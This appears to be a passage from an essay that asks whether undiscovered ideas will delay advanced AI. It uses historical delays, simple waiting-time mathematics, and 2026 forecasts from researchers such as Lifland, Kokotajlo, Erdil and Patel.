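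Experiments on small models can't settle such questions. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that gave no evidence that a model trained on texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe could reason its way to the Sun-centred view. But one of the models had only 110 million weights and often wrote unstable text, so its failure is weak evidence about more capable ones.

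Researchers can also test capable models on ideas newer than their training data. *Reconstruction* (2026) proposes giving a model only references from before a paper's publication, with their identities hidden, and checking whether it can recover the paper's idea. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) uses papers newer than nearly all the models it tests. When asked to recite these papers, the models could reproduce almost nothing, and those that reproduced more scored slightly lower on generating ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares one model's proposals with papers from before and after its March 2026 data cutoff. The proposals matched the later papers' citations better than the earlier papers' citations, so papers leaked into the training data do not explain the matches.

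These tests show whether a model can anticipate what people publish within months, but people who had read the same work failed to use the late ideas for years. A closer test would train a capable model on text from before 2005 and ask it to make deep networks easier to train, but nobody seems to have published such a test. There should be enough text, since Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens from before 1913. Researchers would also have to give the model a modern computer in some trials and a 2005 computer in others, to see whether better hardware alone led it to ReLU.

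## What do past delays say about steps still ahead?

The late ideas discussed so far, from backpropagation to the transformer, include only ones that somebody found. Any idea that has been too hard for anyone to find is missing from the list, so some delays could be longer than the longest one on it.

Suppose AI needs ten ideas, which can be found in any order. Five have an expected wait of 20 years each, and the other five 2,000 years each. After 70 years of steady work, the field will probably have found at least four of the easier ideas, and there is an 84% chance that it will have found none of the hard ones. A historian who averages the delays of the ideas found so far will get about 18 years, while the average expected wait for all ten is 1,010 years.

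Every evolutionary step needed to produce observers must lie in their past. Because of this selection effect, no necessary step is still ahead, but we can infer little from the dates about how hard each step was. In AI research the dates are more informative, but some necessary ideas may not have been found yet. The earlier argument that the ideas already found were very unlikely to be as hard as Carter's evolutionary steps therefore doesn't apply to ideas still missing.

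AI researchers can observe that they haven't succeeded yet, whereas a planet where intelligent life never evolved has nobody to observe the failure. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses this observation to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work people can. Davidson bases the forecast on the years, researchers and compute already devoted to AGI, and on nobody having built it by the end of 2020. Epoch AI says the approach assumes we know almost nothing about how AI works.

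In a simple version of the mathematics, someone who gives a project a chance $p$ of success in its first year should, after $n$ years of failure, give it a chance of

$$\frac{1}{1/p + n}$$

in the next. If $p$ is 1%, 60 years of failure lower the yearly chance to 0.6%. If $p$ is 10%, they lower it to 1.4%. Failure is thus strong evidence against early optimism but barely changes the mind of someone who expected a long wait. It also can't show whether the field lacks one hard idea, several easy ones or only a bigger computer.

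### How growing effort shortens a wait

Past delays also come from a much smaller field. Suppose the chance of finding an idea is proportional to the effort spent looking, and let $m$ be the median wait in years if effort stays at its present level. The field then has an even chance of success once it has put in $m$ years' worth of present effort. If effort grows at a continuous rate $g$, the amount accumulated by time $t$ is

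$$\int_0^t e^{gs}\,ds = \frac{e^{gt}-1}{g}$$

Setting this equal to $m$ gives the new median wait:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+gm)}{g}$$

With $m = 50$ and $g = 0.3$ (35% growth a year), the median is $\ln(16)/0.3$, or about 9 years. The table gives the result for easier and harder ideas.

| Median wait at constant effort | If effort grows 35% a year | If effort grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 2.5 years |
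| 50 years | 9.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 500 years | 17 years | 6.7 years |
| 5,000 years | 24 years | 9.2 years |

By these numbers, even very hard ideas look close, but only if growth continues for the whole period. After 24 years at 35% a year, a field of 10,000 people would grow to more than 13 million. If growth stopped after ten years and effort stayed at 20 times its present level, the 500-year idea would take 32 years and the 5,000-year idea about 256.

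The formula also assumes that people can divide the search among themselves. If finding an idea takes 40 three-month experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, the search takes ten years no matter how many people join. A milder problem is that people in larger groups duplicate more of each other's work. If doubling the effort raises the discovery rate by only 41%, the effective growth rate halves, and the 50-year idea takes 14 years instead of 9.

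Shared mistakes are harder to allow for. The three American groups that tried to train hidden layers in the 1960s all treated neurons as on-off switches, and a fourth group that did the same would have added little. Suppose there is a 30% chance that today's field shares such a mistake about the 50-year idea, and that new researchers adopt it as they arrive, so the median wait stays at 50 years despite the growth. The chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years is then about 23%. Without the shared mistake, it would be about one in 100 million, so almost all the risk of a long wait comes from the possibility that the formula doesn't apply.

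Thousands of copies of one AI model might be more prone to shared mistakes than thousands of people, since the copies were trained on the same text and tend to behave in similar ways. But a model is also trained on the literature of neighbouring fields. Neuroscientists routinely used max(0, x) for years before a student's contact with them helped bring it into deep learning. A model would not need that contact to come across the formula, though it would still need a reason to try it.

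### What each explanation predicts

If past ideas were mostly delayed until experiments became affordable, new ones should keep arriving while compute grows and slow down when that growth slows. Gwern holds roughly this view. By Barnett's figures, the compute used to develop new ideas has grown 2.5-fold a year, mostly because budgets grew.

Suppose one useful idea arrives with each doubling of compute. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an idea arrives every nine months. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only through falling prices, about 1.3-fold a year, and an idea would arrive every 2.6 years. Such a slowdown would support the compute-limited explanation, but it would be hard to interpret if the number of researchers levelled off at the same time.

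Forecasters have long treated compute as the main limit. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts several attempts to predict AGI by comparing computers with the human brain. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 and counted better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look much better now than they did in 2020, but the same general method also produced Moravec's failed prediction of 2010.

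If the past delays came from slow insights instead, adding researchers, human or machine, should help more. AI companies are already adding machines quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much work the agents do, including some that has little to do with looking for new ideas.

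The two explanations differ most in what they predict if the number of researchers grows while compute stays fixed. Suppose the discovery rate is proportional to $L^a C^{1-a}$, where $L$ is the number of researchers, $C$ is compute, and $a$ measures how much researchers matter. With 100 times as many researchers and the same compute, ideas arrive ten times as fast if $a$ is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as fast if $a$ is 0.1. The history of AI isn't enough to determine $a$, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together. Better judgment can also substitute for compute, which makes the effects of researchers and compute harder to separate. The best model in TasteVal needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts to get the same results.

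### Counting the insights that remain

Another way to forecast AI is to count the ideas directly. The Median Group, a research organisation, built an interactive model from a list of major technical insights in AI's history. The user guesses what percentage of all AI discoveries people have already made, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. A passage quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* defines insights as advances in understanding that improve performance without using more resources, and argues that allocating computing power well won't be enough without them.

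Separating ideas from compute is sensible, because otherwise a forecaster could count the same progress twice. But the forecast depends heavily on the user's guess. Suppose the field made a fraction $f$ of all discoveries in its first $T$ years and continues at the same average rate. The remaining time is then

$$T\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

With $T = 70$, the forecast is 8 years if people have made 90% of the discoveries, 70 years if they have made 50%, and 630 years if they have made 10%. The number of insights on the list cancels out of the formula. A longer list would not make the forecast more certain, because nobody can count the ideas missing from it.

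The list of past insights does matter if the forecaster uses it to estimate how fast ideas have been arriving lately, and the forecast then depends on what counts as one insight. Someone who counts ten insights in the past decade and thinks that 30 more are needed would forecast 30 years. Another person might count the transformer's removal of recurrence, its scaling of dot products and its way of marking word positions as three insights, split the other ideas in the same way, and reach 30 for the same decade. If that person also thinks that 30 more are needed, the forecast falls to ten years.

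Dating the start of a search raises the same difficulty. The transformer took 61 years counting from 1956, soon after AI research began, and less than three counting from Bahdanau's attention paper. Neither number is a natural estimate of how long the next idea of similar importance will take.

Counting insights also treats each one as necessary and equally valuable. ReLU, batch normalization and orthogonal starting weights would count as three insights, although any one of them could get an error signal through many layers. An insight's value can also change. The transformer's lead over the LSTM, for example, grows with compute. Insight counts can illustrate what a belief about missing ideas implies, but they provide little evidence for that belief.

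### Missing ideas in the forecasts of 2026

The most prominent forecasts of 2026 don't count ideas. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is the August update from the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, and it hardly changed the group's forecasts. Its favoured method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The method subtracts one from this speedup, estimates how often the result doubles, and extends the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. For example, if the speedup has gone from 1.5 to 2, the next doubling takes it to 3.

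By November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a speedup by then was less than 4%.

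All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will become a superhuman researcher, using several methods, most of which extrapolate recent trends. These trends include AI's skill at choosing experiments, the speedups that researchers report, and the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated. The central estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. None of the methods includes a separate term for ideas that nobody has had yet.

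This omission is less serious than it sounds. Researchers needed new ideas throughout the period that produced the trends, so extending a trend assumes that ideas will keep arriving at a similar pace. Someone extending the language-model trend from 2019 would not have needed to know which improvements were coming. But extending the trend would give no warning of a step like one of Hanson's locks, where partial progress brings no benefit. AI could keep getting better at existing research until only that step remained. Several of the methods also use reports from the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

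Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems with a fixed pool of compute keep finding better ways to use it, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be highly confident that the feedback loop would continue for many orders of magnitude. This is mostly a dispute about $a$ in the formula above, and Erdil can hold this view without naming a missing idea.

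People who think an idea is still missing can point to weaknesses in current systems. AI needs far more data than a person does to learn many skills. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. The person who posted the Median Group's model also thought AGI would require new theoretical breakthroughs. But people can believe this and still expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems use data inefficiently, and expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated research. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

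Whether that is reasonable depends much more on future acceleration than on the acceleration so far. If ideas arrived 1.7 times as fast from now on, a median wait of 50 years would fall to 29. If effort instead grew tenfold every year, it would fall to about two. Someone who thinks the missing idea is hard can therefore agree with Kokotajlo about everything METR has measured and still expect to wait decades.

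Patel's case for fast discovery is based on AI's results in mathematics. AI systems have solved hundreds of important problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, by searching persistently and connecting ideas from different fields. Patel thinks most progress in AI research comes the same way, because laboratories need methods that work and can do without new theory. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

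The transformer is Patel's example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued in an unfinished essay that people could have invented it two years earlier, since by 2017 many researchers already saw attention as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long texts. The earlier hardware comparison supports him. A persistent searcher who tried many combinations of known parts in 2015 might well have found the transformer, and tireless AI agents would be suited to that kind of work.

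ReLU fits Patel's argument less well. Cindy Wu argues that the hard part of improving a measure of progress is defining the measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Researchers in 1990 also had a good measure, the error rate on new digits. But ReLU alone did not substantially improve the digit reader, so an agent trying to lower that error rate might have discarded it. A measure has to show an idea's benefit in trials small enough for the searcher to run. Today's searchers can run far larger trials than those of 1990, which supports Patel's argument, but they can't know whether the next important idea needs even larger ones.

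Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they object that most tests of it use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Rejection doesn't prove that a paper has no value, since computer vision reviewers once rejected work by LeCun's group despite its better results. Still, the agents' papers are more direct evidence about open-ended research than a trend in programming speed is.

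The result may not stay true for long, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. They also expect organisations to take time to change after a capability arrives. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is about adoption, so it could be right even if AI agents found every missing idea next year.
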